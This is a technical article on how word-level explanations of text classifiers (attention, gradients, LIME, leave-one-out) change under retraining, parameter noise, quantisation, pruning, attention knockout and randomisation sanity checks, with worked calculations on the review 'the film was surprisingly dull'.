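Some researchers hold that two models with identical predictions should have identical explanations, so any change in highlights between them is a fault in the explanation method. Others hold that two models can reach the same answer in different ways, and that a faithful explanation should show the difference. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) supports the second view with a proof that, for any two-label classifier, one can construct another that assigns the same labels everywhere but has arbitrarily different gradients, except very close to the boundary between the labels. Agreement on every label therefore places almost no limit on how much gradient scores can differ. The proof concerns a specially built model, so it does not establish how much the gradients of two trained models will differ.

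Attention highlights can also disagree because one model's encoder has copied the evidence from "dull" into its representation of "surprisingly", and attention gives that word the weight instead. Deleting "dull" would remove the evidence in both models, although only one heatmap marks that word. A reader can't tell from the two heatmaps alone whether this has happened or the models use different words.

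Agreement between training runs doesn't prove that highlights are faithful, either. In Bai and colleagues' experiment, attention assigned some of four meaningless letters to positive reviews and the rest to negative reviews, with the same split over ten training runs. The sentences without "John" are a milder case. Stability also depends on the explanation method. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* describes three chest X-ray classifiers whose stability ranking reversed when the method changed.

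Whether a highlight that changes with the seed is wrong depends on the claim it is used to support. The claim that the classifier relied on "parties" and "government" may be true of the third news model and false of the first two. The claim that these words mark the article as news is about the text, and one model's highlight is weak support for it when equally good models highlight other words. Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues give the example of an automated legal judgment. If many equivalent models would produce the same verdict with different justifications, the one given to the defendant is partly arbitrary, even if it is faithful to the model that produced it.

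They thought the situation would be less troubling if the explanations formed a few groups, each matching a sensible reading of the text. Bogaert, Escouflaire and colleagues later looked for such groups in their models' explanations and found no clear ones, though their search was not exhaustive.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that even a faithful explanation depends on which model training happened to produce. They work for Guide Labs, a company that builds its own interpretable models, and propose fixing the form of the explanation before training, including the list of concepts it may use and how the model represents a missing word. This would make explanations from different runs easier to compare, but the parameters would still vary, so the runs could still give different words the highest scores.

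The words that many models agree on do seem to be informative. Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues averaged each word's relevance over 1,000 articles and kept the words that ranked in the top hundred for at least five of ten models. These included reporting verbs for news and words such as "disaster" for opinion. The researchers derived nine new features from the patterns and added them to the logistic regression. Its accuracy rose from 76.8 to 80.6 per cent on articles from a newspaper not used in training.

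## How a parameter error reaches the highlighted words

Retraining a classifier with a new random seed changes all of its parameters at once, so it is hard to trace a changed highlight back to its cause. It is easier when only the attention parameters change after training, for instance because a developer has rounded them or added noise. The error shifts the attention scores, which changes the attention weights, and these change the output and the saliency scores. For a single layer of attention, one can calculate the largest change possible at each step.

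### From the parameters to the order of the words

In the dot-product formula, the query and key parameters affect a word's score only through one combined vector $g$:

$$s_t = g \cdot h_t, \qquad g = \frac{W_K^\top q}{\sqrt d}$$

An error turns $g$ into $g + D$. If the key matrix is off by a matrix $E$ and the query by a vector $r$, then $D = (E^\top q + W_K^\top r + E^\top r)/\sqrt d$. In the additive formula, $v$ corresponds to $g$, and the tanh output vector corresponds to the state.

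The score of word $t$ moves by $D \cdot h_t$. Since only differences between scores matter, the effect on two words $t$ and $j$ depends on what happens to the gap between them:

$$s_t - s_j \;\longrightarrow\; (s_t - s_j) + D \cdot (h_t - h_j)$$

If word $t$ ranks above word $j$, their order reverses when the added term is negative and larger in magnitude than the original gap. An error that only lengthens or shortens $g$ makes attention more or less concentrated but keeps the words in the same order.

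The dot product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. The top word $t$ therefore keeps its place whenever

$$\|D\| < \min_{j \neq t} \frac{s_t - s_j}{\|h_t - h_j\|}$$

This bound assumes the worst case, in which $D$ points exactly from the leading word's state towards a rival's. If the gap is 1 and the two states are 10 apart, an error of length 0.1 in that direction is enough to produce a tie. In a model with 768-dimensional states, a random error of the same length would typically shift the gap by only about 0.04.

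For random errors it is more useful to calculate a probability. If every component of $D$ is independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the shift in the gap has standard deviation $\sigma\|h_t - h_j\|$, and word $j$ overtakes word $t$ with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{s_t - s_j}{\sigma\,\|h_t - h_j\|}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the probability is 16 per cent for the pair above. Close pairs swap first, so a long review with several words near the top is more likely to change its highlight than a short one with a clear leader.

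### One raised score

In the review "the film was surprisingly dull", "dull" has an attention score of 2 and "surprisingly" has a score of 1. Suppose an error adds 1.5 to the score of "surprisingly" and doesn't change the other four scores. The weight of "surprisingly" rises to 0.52 and that of "dull" falls to 0.32. The output moves from −0.97 to −0.41, and the probability of "positive" rises from 27 to 40 per cent. The label is still "negative", but the heatmap now highlights "surprisingly" most strongly.

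The other saliency methods respond differently to the same error.

| | surprisingly, before | dull, before | surprisingly, after | dull, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| Weight × contribution | 0.08 | −1.07 | 0.21 | −0.64 |
| Gradient times input, through the attention step | 0.35 | −2.18 | 1.28 | −1.65 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.34 | −1.19 | 0.90 | −0.74 |

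"Dull" still ranks first by weight times contribution, by a factor of three. It is the only word with a negative contribution, so as long as the output is negative, its product must be larger in size than those of all the other words combined. The attention highlight changes at a shift of 1, the label at 2.59, and the top word by weight times contribution at 2.61, when "surprisingly" takes first place.

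Comparing two words by the size of $a_t u_t$ is the same as comparing them by $s_t + \ln|u_t|$. The contributions $u_t$ and $u_j$ add $\ln|u_t/u_j|$, in this case $\ln 5$ or 1.61, to the leading word's margin. If the leading word has the smaller contribution, they reduce the margin. If the encoder has copied the same evidence to both words, they add nothing, and the ranking is as fragile as the attention weights.

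Leave-one-out is the surprise in the table. By absolute size, "surprisingly" now scores higher than "dull". When all the words keep their states and $b = 0$, the score of word $j$ is

$$\frac{a_j\,(u_j - f)}{1 - a_j}$$

The numerator is the same product that appears in the training signal. Deleting "surprisingly" frees more than half of the attention, and most of that goes to "dull", so the output drops to −1.31. Deleting "dull" instead raises the output to 0.33, which is a smaller change but reverses the label. Both scores correctly describe the disturbed classifier. A developer who ranks words by absolute score would highlight "surprisingly", while one who shows only the words that support "negative" would highlight "dull".

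### How far the output can move

The label survived because the output depends on the weights only through an average. If $a'_t$ are the weights after the error and $f'$ is the new output, then

$$|f' - f| \;\le\; \big(\max_t u_t - \min_t u_t\big)\cdot \tfrac12 \sum_t |a'_t - a_t|$$

The last factor is the total variation distance, which is the share of attention that moved from some words to others. In the example it is 0.33, and the contributions span 2.4, so the output could have moved by at most 0.79. Since the output started at −0.97, a move of that size could not have changed the label. The output moved by 0.56.

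The score shifts limit the share of attention that can move. Let $R$ be the difference between the largest and the smallest shift $D \cdot h_t$ in the text. The odds of any group of words (its share of attention divided by the rest) can change by a factor of at most $e^R$, so at most $\tanh(R/4)$ of the attention can move. Together, the two limits guarantee that the example's label won't change for any error with $R$ below 1.72. The highlight is guaranteed not to change only when $R$ is below 1, so some errors can change the highlight but not the label.

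If the output is close to zero and one word holds most of the attention, a small error can instead reverse the label without changing the highlight. A more confident prediction is not necessarily more robust, because making the output vector $w$ longer scales the output and the spread of contributions equally (when $b = 0$), so the permitted error stays the same.

### Where the weights enter a gradient

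Lopardo and colleagues derived exact gradients for a one-layer transformer classifier with $K$ heads and no other encoder, so the state $h_t$ is simply the embedding of a word and its position. For head $i$, let $w_i$ combine the value and output matrices, so that $u_t^{(i)} = w_i \cdot h_t$, and let $g_i$ combine the query and key matrices as above. Their result can then take this form:

$$\nabla_{h_t} f = \frac1K \sum_{i=1}^{K} a_t^{(i)} \Big[\, w_i + \big(u_t^{(i)} - \bar u^{(i)}\big)\, g_i \Big]$$

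The first term, $a_t^{(i)} w_i$, is the effect of changing the word's state while the attention weights stay fixed. An attention error affects this term only through the weight. The second term accounts for the change in the word's score when its state changes, which shifts attention towards the word or away from it. An attention error affects this term through the weight $a_t^{(i)}$, the average contribution $\bar u^{(i)}$ (which depends on all the weights), and $g_i$, which it changes directly.

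Lopardo and colleagues see an advantage in gradients because they include the value and output layers, which a heatmap of attention weights ignores. How much this corrects the highlights depends on how the developer turns the gradient into a number. If the developer blocks the gradient at the attention step, only the first term remains. With one head, the length of that term ranks the words in the same order as attention does, so the error in the example would move this highlight to "surprisingly" as well.

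Gradient times input does include the individual contributions. For one head it equals

$$a_t u_t + a_t\,(u_t - \bar u)\, s_t$$

and this formula gives the third row of the table above. "Dull" is still first after the error, but its lead over "surprisingly" has shrunk from a factor of about six to 1.3. If the faulty score belonged to a word that contributes nothing, such as "the", the first part would be zero however much attention the word had. The second part would generally not be, because the word still takes attention from the others.

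An error can also change gradient times input without changing any attention weight. Suppose it adds 5 to every attention score $s_t$. The weights and the output stay the same, but the saliency score of "the" rises from 0 to 0.35 because the gradient-times-input formula contains $s_t$ itself instead of a difference between scores.

With several heads, the gradient also reflects how strongly each head affects the output, unlike a plain average of attention weights. To a first approximation, the gradient is proportional to the attention weights, which Lopardo and colleagues offer as a partial explanation for the correlation between gradient and attention scores. They caution that this may not hold in deeper models.

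### Where the weights enter LIME

LIME replaces random words with a placeholder and fits a linear formula to the results. For long texts without repeated words, Lopardo and colleagues approximate the coefficient of the word at position $t$ as

$$\beta_t \approx \frac{3}{2K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big(a_t^{(i)}u_t^{(i)} - \tilde a_t^{(i)}\tilde u_t^{(i)}\Big)$$

Here $\tilde u_t$ is the placeholder's contribution at that position, and $\tilde a_t$ is its weight when placeholders replace every word. The approximation also requires many altered copies of the text, an input window much longer than the text, and bounded scores and contributions.

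The first product is the word's weight times its contribution, so the value and output layers again reduce the effect of attention on words that contribute little. The second product is the same quantity for the placeholder. An attention error usually changes both, because $D$ shifts the placeholder's score too. An error that affected only the placeholder would change the LIME scores of every word in the text. LIME also gives a word a score near zero if its product is about the same as the placeholder's, so Lopardo and colleagues recommend choosing the placeholder's embedding carefully.

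Simple cases show that the formula needs two corrections. If all the scores are equal, including the placeholder's, the attention weights never change and the output is an exactly linear function of which words are present. A linear fit must then recover the exact coefficients, without the factor 3/2. This factor is the same for every word, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

The other correction can affect it. Suppose every word contributes 1, and so does the placeholder. The output is 1 for every altered copy, so all the LIME scores must be zero, but the formula gives $1.5\,(a_t - \tilde a_t)$. The proof drops a small effect at each position: replacing one word changes the softmax total and with it the weights of all the other words. Added up over the whole window, these effects can be as large as the coefficient itself. For one head, including them gives

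$$\beta_t \approx a_t\,(u_t - \bar u) - \tilde a_t\,(\tilde u_t - \bar u)$$

The original ranking is accurate if the average contribution $\bar u$ is close to zero. Otherwise a word that contributes nothing can still get a LIME score because it takes attention from other words, as "the" did under leave-one-out. Lopardo and colleagues found a very good match between their formula and LIME's output on a 99-token review. Over the whole test set, the average distance between the formula's coefficients and LIME's was 0.808, which is hard to judge without knowing the coefficients' typical size.

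All of these formulas assume one layer, no residual connections and no nonlinear steps other than the softmax. Lopardo and colleagues warn that approximation errors could accumulate over several layers. They trained a classifier with six layers and six heads on IMDB, reaching 82.2 per cent accuracy, and compared LIME scores with the average attention in its first layer on one negative review. The correlation was −0.42, or 0.67 when they ignored the signs of the LIME scores. LIME and attention were clearly related on that review, but one review isn't enough to tell whether the one-layer formulas hold for six layers.

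### What depth adds

Brunner and colleagues measured how much a deep transformer mixes the words of a text, using pre-trained BERT and 408 sentence pairs from MRPC. For every state in every layer, they calculated the gradient with respect to each input embedding, which measures how strongly the state responds to a small change in that embedding. They then converted the lengths of these gradients into shares that sum to 1.

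| | After layer 1 | After layer 6 | After layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median share of the position's own word | 30.6% | 14.4% | 10.7% |
| Positions where another word has the largest share | 0% | 18% | 30% |

Except at the CLS position, most of the rest comes from nearby words, although distant words gain influence in the upper layers. A heatmap of last-layer weights would label nearly a third of the positions with a word that is not the main influence on the state there. Brunner and colleagues could still identify 93 per cent of the input words from their last-layer states by applying a learned linear transformation and picking the nearest word in the text. A position can keep a recognisable trace of its own word and still respond more strongly to others. The shares measure sensitivity, which is not quite the same as how much of a word's information the state contains.

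Mixing the states weakens the protection that contributions gave in the example. If the states of "surprisingly" and "dull" each take 45 per cent from the other, their contributions become −0.68 and −0.92, and the extra margin in the ranking by weight times contribution falls from 1.61 to 0.30. With an equal mixture, the two states would be identical, and no method that scores them could distinguish the two words.

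An error in a lower layer also changes the states that the next layer receives, by an amount $\Delta h_t$. Even if the next layer's own attention parameters are intact, its scores change by $g \cdot \Delta h_t$, and the contributions change as well. The contributions may therefore also be wrong in a deep model, whereas in the one-layer calculation they were unaffected and could partly compensate for a wrong weight. Residual connections still carry part of the original states upwards.

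The rule for combining heads determines how visible an error in one head is. Suppose that eleven of twelve heads give "dull" a weight of 0.3 and "the" a weight of 0.05, while a disturbed head gives them 0.02 and 0.9. The average over heads is 0.28 for "dull" and 0.12 for "the", so "dull" is still highlighted. The maximum is 0.3 for "dull" and 0.9 for "the", so the highlight moves to "the". However, averaging can hide an important fault if the disturbed head has by far the largest effect on the output, because the prediction may change considerably while the averaged heatmap looks almost normal.

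### Adding noise to DistilBERT

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) reports an experiment with noise in a real transformer. Most of the paper concerns correlated columns in tabular data, where they prove that no ranking of features can be faithful to each model, stable across models and complete. The text experiment is a short addition, which they describe as "preliminary evidence" and not an extension of the proof.

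They started from the base version of DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, and made ten variants by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. They describe the noise as added to "attention weights" in one passage but mention "all parameters" in a later one, so it is unclear how much of the model they changed. Either way, they must mean learned parameters, not the shares of attention. They scored each token in ten test sentences by the attention it received, averaged over all heads and layers, and checked whether neighbouring tokens changed places between variants.

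Of 59 neighbouring pairs, 88 per cent were unstable, meaning their order flipped at a rate above 10 per cent. The flip rate was 50 per cent for the pair "extremely" and "poor" and 40 per cent for "not" and "bad". Over whole sentences, the rank correlation between variants averaged 0.637.

Caraker and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on 2,000 SST-2 sentences with five different seeds. Only 14.5 per cent of the pairs were unstable, and the rank correlation was 0.956. Training for three passes through the data instead of one also left 14.5 per cent of pairs unstable. They attribute the difference from the noise experiment to the size of the parameter changes, which was around 0.001 for fine-tuning and around 0.02 for the noise.

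This explanation agrees with the probability formula above, in which multiplying the noise by 20 also multiplies the standard deviation of every score shift by 20. The two percentages are not strictly comparable. No whole number of pairs out of 59 gives 14.5 per cent (8 out of 55 would), so the fine-tuning test probably used a slightly different set. Also, with five models, one differing result is enough to exceed the 10 per cent threshold, but with ten variants it apparently takes two. These differences are too small to explain the gap between 14.5 and 88 per cent.

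A more serious problem is that an unstable pair does not necessarily change the highlights, because two neighbouring tokens near the bottom of the ranking can swap places without affecting what a reader sees. The base model also has no trained output layer for sentiment. Caraker and colleagues describe the noise as representing the full set of equally good models, but they report no accuracy for the noisy variants and so have not shown that these are still equally good. The noise is also not simply a stronger version of retraining, since "particularly" and "sharp" flipped at a rate of 10 per cent under noise and 60 per cent under fine-tuning.

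### Rounded and pruned models

Developers often quantise a model, which means rounding its parameters to store them with fewer bits. With evenly spaced values over a fixed range, 8 bits allow 255 steps and 4 bits allow 15, so the rounding errors are 17 times as large at 4 bits. Suppose the components of $g$ lie between −1 and 1, two states are 10 apart, and the rounding errors are independent. Two words whose scores differ by 0.3 then have about a 22 per cent chance of swapping order at 4 bits and practically no chance at 8 bits.

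No published study appears to measure how quantising or pruning a text classifier changes its highlighted words. The closest work is *Same Predictions, Different Reasons* (2026), which compares explanations of image classifiers at different precisions. It used LIME to rank parts of the image by importance. For VGG-19, the overlap between the top fifth before and after quantisation was 0.692 at 8 bits and 0.440 at 4 bits. An overlap of 0.440 means that the two selections share about 61 per cent of their area. For MobileNet-V2 at 4 bits, the overlap was 0.146, or about a quarter of the area, while DenseNet-161 hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.984 between its LIME scores. The number of bits alone therefore does not determine how much an explanation changes. *Attribution Preservation in Network Compression for Reliable Network Interpretation* (2020) had already shown examples of compressed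 image classifiers that kept the correct label but had different heatmaps.

In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) removed up to 16 attention layers from each of five large language models. They scored the words in 200 texts from each of eight datasets using LIME and Kernel SHAP, which also works by removing words, and tested faithfulness by deleting the highest-scoring words or keeping only those. Removing layers often made the scores less faithful, sometimes while accuracy was stable. They did not measure whether the same words still scored highest, and removing a whole layer is a much larger change than rounding its parameters.

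Llama-2's accuracy on two film-review tasks is also weak evidence of whether pruning preserved a working classifier. On the two-label SST-2 sentences, its accuracy was stable but no better than guessing, at 49.4 per cent before pruning and 49.1 per cent with eight attention layers removed. On Rotten Tomatoes, removing a single layer raised its accuracy from 62.3 to 78.0 per cent.

Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, came close to measuring whether quantisation changes the highlighted words. They used integrated gradients to find the most important input token at 16, 8 and 4 bits, but only to count the internal units that mattered most for a prediction. On a set of yes/no questions, the count rose from 966 at 16 bits to 1,104 at 4 bits for Phi-2, and fell from 1,487 to 1,113 for Mistral-7B. They saw no drastic change overall, but similar counts could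 come from different units, and the counts don't show whether the top token stayed the same. Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, studied explanations that quantised models write in words, and found moderate declines of up to 4.4 per cent in quality and 3.9 per cent in faithfulness. Because those explanations are generated text, the declines can't be used to estimate how much highlighted words would change.

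## Tests that alter the trained model

Researchers change trained models to test whether highlighted words matter to the prediction. They can overwrite the attention weights during a single prediction to see whether positions with a lot of attention also have a lot of influence. They can also replace the stored parameters with random numbers to see whether a saliency method depends on what the model has learned.

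### Erasing one position

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, let the encoder compute its states as usual, then set one attention weight to zero and divided the others by their sum so that they again added up to 1. They then ran the rest of the classifier with these weights. In the review "the film was surprisingly dull", erasing "dull" this way moves the output from −0.97 to 0.22, the same change that leave-one-out produced when the other words kept their states. Without the rescaling, the remaining weights would add up to 0.46 and the output would be 0.10. They rescaled because the averaged state would otherwise shrink towards zero, which never happens in training.

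The test concerns the encoder's states, which may contain evidence from several words. Serrano and Smith chose the test as the lowest standard an attention heatmap could be expected to meet.

The tests covered 24 trained classifiers, one for each pairing of six architectures with four datasets: Yahoo Answers questions on ten topics, IMDB reviews with ten possible ratings, and Amazon and Yelp reviews with five. Three of the architectures were hierarchical, with one attention layer over the words of each sentence and another over the sentences. The other three had a single attention layer over all the words. In each group of three, one architecture had a recurrent encoder, one had a convolutional encoder and one had no encoder. The tests altered only the last attention layer, so in the hierarchical models they erased whole sentences.

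For each text, Serrano and Smith compared erasing the most attended position $i^*$ with erasing another position $r$, chosen at random:

$$\Delta\mathrm{JS} = \mathrm{JSD}[p, q_{i^*}] - \mathrm{JSD}[p, q_r]$$

Here $p$ contains the original label probabilities and $q$ the probabilities after the erasure. The difference was positive for the vast majority of texts, so the top position usually had more influence. Nearly all the negative values were close to zero, and they tended to occur when the two weights were similar. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026), a review, summarises the study as finding that removing low-attention tokens sometimes caused "catastrophic failures", but the results above are much milder.

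But many of the positive differences were also close to zero, even when the top weight exceeded the random one by 0.4. The label seldom changed either. In the hierarchical recurrent model for Yahoo Answers, only erasing the top sentence flipped the label in 8.7 per cent of cases, only erasing the random one did so in 1.3 per cent, and neither did in 89.6 per cent. On the other datasets, neither erasure flipped the label in at least 84.2 per cent of cases, although these models usually divide their attention among ten sentences or fewer.

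An unchanged label does not prove that the erased sentence was unimportant. In the two-label classifier with $b = 0$, erasing position $j$ gives the output

$$f' = \frac{f - a_j u_j}{1 - a_j}$$

so the label flips only if $a_j u_j$ has the same sign as $f$ and is larger in size. Suppose two sentences each contribute −0.5 to an output of −1. Erasing either one leaves the output negative, even though the prediction rests entirely on the two of them. Serrano and Smith suggest that such redundancy is part of the explanation: a question about sport may contain several sentences that each reveal the topic.

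### Removing positions until the label changes

To measure the importance of several positions together, Serrano and Smith removed positions one at a time until the predicted label changed. They tried four orders: random, by attention weight, by gradient, and by the product of gradient and attention weight. The gradient measures how the probability of the predicted label responds to a change in one attention weight. If another order regularly needs fewer removals than the order by attention weight, then attention weights don't rank the positions by their importance to the decision.

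In the two-label classifier, the output's gradient with respect to $a_t$ is $u_t$, so the gradient order ranks positions by their contributions $u_t$, while the product order ranks them by $a_t u_t$. If $b = 0$, the product order needs the fewest possible removals to change the label, because the label depends only on the sign of the sum of the remaining products. This is not guaranteed with five or ten labels. Serrano and Smith did not treat any of the orders as the correct one.

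Removing positions in order of attention often flipped the label with fewer removals than removing them at random, but the gradient order usually needed fewer still. For ten of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order on more than half of the test texts. For all 16, the texts where the gradient order needed fewer outnumbered those where the attention order did by at least 1.6 to 1. The product order often needed slightly fewer removals than the gradient order.

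In 14 of the 24 models, however, erasing the most attended position first flipped more labels than first erasing the position with the highest gradient. This makes sense because a word with a large contribution but almost no weight can't flip the label alone. In all 24 models, the product order flipped more labels at the first step than attention did, so the information missing from a heatmap is again the contribution.

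How many words Serrano and Smith had to remove to change the label depended heavily on the encoder. With a single attention layer and a recurrent encoder, they often had to remove a very large share of the words, and in several settings the median share was 100 per cent or close to it. The label changed after far fewer removals with a convolutional encoder, which mixes only neighbouring words, and after fewer still with no encoder, where ranking words by attention worked at least as well as ranking them by gradient.

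The formula suggests how this can happen. If a recurrent encoder copies the evidence to every position, all the contributions may have the same sign, and any weighted average of them then has that sign too. In that case, removing states can't flip the label until none are left. At that point Serrano and Smith gave the classification layer a vector of zeros, and they excluded the texts whose label still did not change. Ranking such a model's states, in any order, can't show a reader which few words decided the label.

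### Blocking attention in language models

In transformers, researchers usually intervene before the softmax by setting the attention score between two chosen positions to minus infinity. The weight becomes zero and, as *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) points out, its share goes to the other positions. This attention knockout is the same operation as erasing the weight and rescaling the others, but the layers above then recompute their own attention from the altered states.

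Khan, P and Shaik (2026) used it in *Deneb-Vritra* on a text classifier called Laya, a transformer encoder with 421 million parameters. Laya takes a text, a question and several possible answers, each with a short name and a one-sentence description. It scores each answer at a marker token placed before that answer. The description is supposed to define the answer, but when the researchers moved the names onto the wrong descriptions, their fine-tuned version of Laya chose the answer with the correct name in 66.9 per cent of 320 questions.

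They then blocked attention from each marker to the name of its own answer in layers 14 to 17 of 28. The classifier followed the name in only 16.2 per cent of questions, while its accuracy with the names in their proper places stayed at 90 per cent. Blocking attention from the markers to the question, the text or the other answers had no effect. This is strong evidence that the misleading names influenced the decision through the connections between each marker and its own answer's name.

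The attention weights roughly indicated which layers mattered, but not which heads. The amount of attention had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the knockout effects across layers, but 0.01 across heads. A developer who displayed a heatmap of the head with the strongest attention to the names would therefore have had no reason to think that this head mattered. No single head mattered much, as removing one had an effect of at most 8.8 percentage points.

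Khan and colleagues also examined versions they had fine-tuned with randomised names, and these models rarely followed the name. Blocking the markers' attention to the descriptions brought the rate of following it back up to between 56 and 58 per cent. The connection to the names still worked, but the descriptions normally outweighed it. A knockout can therefore have little effect because another route is stronger, even when the blocked route works. The questions were synthetic, with labels from language models, and all the results concern one architecture. Nine of the twelve scorable predictions the researchers had written down beforehand were wrong, including the one about where in the network the names would have their effect.

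In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) tested next-word prediction, rather than classification, in four models that generate text. They added a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation instead of blocking attention. The largest constant, 2, increased the attention these tokens received by 16 to 24 per cent. Predictions did not improve significantly in GPT-2 or LLaMA-1B. In OPT-1.3B, gains at short distances offset losses at long ones. LLaMA-3B seemed to get worse, though that test used only two random seeds.

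Dangal and Shakya conclude that such tokens help through the information in their states, not through the amount of attention they get. This is plausible, but their intervention may have been too weak to establish it. Adding 2 to a score multiplies its exponential by 7.4. If the other scores had stayed the same, a rise of only 16 to 24 per cent would mean that the favoured tokens already held about 80 per cent of the attention. The researchers also checked the rise only at a distance of five tokens, but the absence of an effect matters most at 40 to 90 tokens.

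The result of a knockout also depends on where researchers apply it. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) reports that, in one case from grid puzzles, blocking attention to the worked examples helped or harmed the answer depending on the layers. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* therefore includes two controls. One blocks attention from an unrelated word, and the other blocks the same connection in randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

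### Unfamiliar states

Erasing an attention weight may change the prediction because the position mattered, or because the later layers receive inputs that did not occur in training. In a one-layer classifier whose remaining weights are rescaled, the new input is still an average of the text's hidden states. The risk of unfamiliar inputs is greater in a deep transformer, because each altered layer passes them to the next.

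The problem is most obvious when researchers remove a whole head. Zero ablation replaces the head's output with zeros, and mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over a set of reference texts. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), which studies models trained for reasoning, explains the difference by splitting a head's output into its average and its deviation from that average on the current text. Mean ablation removes only the deviation. Zero ablation also removes the average, which later layers may rely on for every text, so a large drop in performance after zero ablation shows only that the model depends on the head when nothing replaces its output.

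The choice between zeros and averages sometimes matters little. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing the five most important heads for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, lowered Llama-3.1-8B's performance by an average of 40.6 percentage points using zeros and 36.3 using averages. Removing five random heads lowered it by 6.0 points.

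Removing random heads can harm a model, though. *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry* (2025) tested models that learn a task from examples in the prompt. Removing random heads lowered the accuracy of Llama3-70B only from 81.09 to 77.89 per cent, but that of Llama2-7B from 75.13 to 48.15. A drop of 25 points after removing supposedly important heads from the smaller model would therefore be very little evidence that those heads matter more than others.

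Some tests try to keep the model closer to normal operation. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) restricts attention to the first token and the current one instead of removing it, because language models already tend to give the first token a large share. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) records all the attention weights in a normal run and reuses them while ablating a head, so the ablation can change what later layers pass on but not where they attend. The results were similar to those of ordinary ablation.

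*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* goes further and treats word scores as faithful only if the model was trained for the kind of altered states used to compute them. Serrano and Smith's classifiers did not meet that condition. Bai and colleagues' random attention pretraining would come closer, since it exposes the later layers to many arbitrary attention patterns before testing.

### Randomising the stored parameters

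In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested saliency methods rather than the models themselves. They reasoned that a method is useless for finding faults in a trained model if it gives the same scores when the parameters are random. They devised their test for images, but it can also be applied to text.

1. Compute the saliency scores for a text with the trained model.
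2. Replace the parameters of the output layer with new random starting values and compute the scores again.
3. Keep that layer random, randomise the next layer down as well, and recompute. Continue until the whole model is random. This is cascading randomisation.
4. For the layer-by-layer version, start again from the trained model, randomise a single layer, compute the scores and restore the layer. Do this for every layer in turn.
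5. Compare each new set of scores with the original set.

The usual comparison is the Spearman rank correlation. For $T$ words without ties, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_t d_t^2}{T(T^2-1)}$$

where $d_t$ is the difference between the two ranks of word $t$. If "dull" and "surprisingly" exchange first and second place and the other three words keep theirs, $\rho$ is still 0.9. The most important word has changed, so a comparison of the top few words is a useful addition.

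Cosine similarity can mislead much more, especially for attention weights, which are all positive. For example, the weights 0.22, 0.18, 0.20, 0.21 and 0.19 have a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the weights 0.18, 0.22, 0.20, 0.19 and 0.21, even though the ranking is completely reversed. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a case from image classification in which one method's maps before and after full randomisation had a cosine similarity of 0.963. Their rank correlation was −0.163, and their top tenths overlapped by 10.9 per cent, close to the 10 per cent expected by chance.

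On images, Adebayo and colleagues found that plain gradients changed as they should. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, gave almost the same picture whatever they did to the parameters. It mostly traced the edges of objects, which a simple edge detector can do without training. Maps from gradient times input and integrated gradients still looked like the original object, and the rank correlation stayed high when the researchers ignored the signs of the scores. When they included the signs, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

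If randomising a layer leaves a map unchanged, the map does not depend on what that layer learned and can't reveal an error there. For example, the formula for the attention scores $s_t$ does not include the output vector $w$, so randomising $w$ does not alter the attention heatmap of a one-layer classifier. The heatmap would also look the same if a change to $w$ made "dull" count in favour of "positive". It can change only when the cascade reaches the attention parameters or something below them.

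Passing the test is weak evidence in a method's favour. A method that always highlighted the least attended word would also change when the attention parameters did, and it would still be wrong. Failing the test is not conclusive either. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argues that methods can fail for reasons other than ignoring the parameters, such as dropping the signs of their scores. If a classifier predicts equally well with uniform weights, as some news classifiers do, randomising its attention parameters may barely change its outputs. The scores from a faithful removal method should then barely change either.

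### Two text studies with different results

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, applied cascading randomisation to a BERT classifier for SST-2 film-review sentences. They scored the words with integrated gradients, both in the usual form and without the final multiplication by the input, and repeated the randomisation ten times for each layer. Once the output layer was random, the median cosine similarity and rank correlation with the trained model's scores were both close to zero. The pattern was similar when they averaged over ten sentences.

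On images, the usual form had kept the outline of the object. Kokhlikyan and colleagues attribute the difference to how a word gets its score. Pixel values have a recognisable structure that the components of an embedding lack, and the positive and negative products for one word largely cancel when they are added up.

The median correlation can be near zero even if part of the old ranking remains. A random output layer is as likely to favour "positive" as "negative", which can reverse the sign of every score. If half of the trials gave a correlation of 0.6 and the other half −0.6, the median would be about zero, though the words would have kept much of their order by absolute score. The rank correlations varied more for text than for images, so this may have happened to some extent.

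In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues found far less change. They used four transformer encoders, including BERT and RoBERTa, on four datasets: financial headlines, SST-2, IMDB, and short biographies labelled by profession. For each of the 16 combinations, they trained two classifiers with different starting values in the output layers. They then made an "untrained" version of the first by randomising its output layers but not its encoder, which corresponds to the start of a cascade, not to a fully random model.

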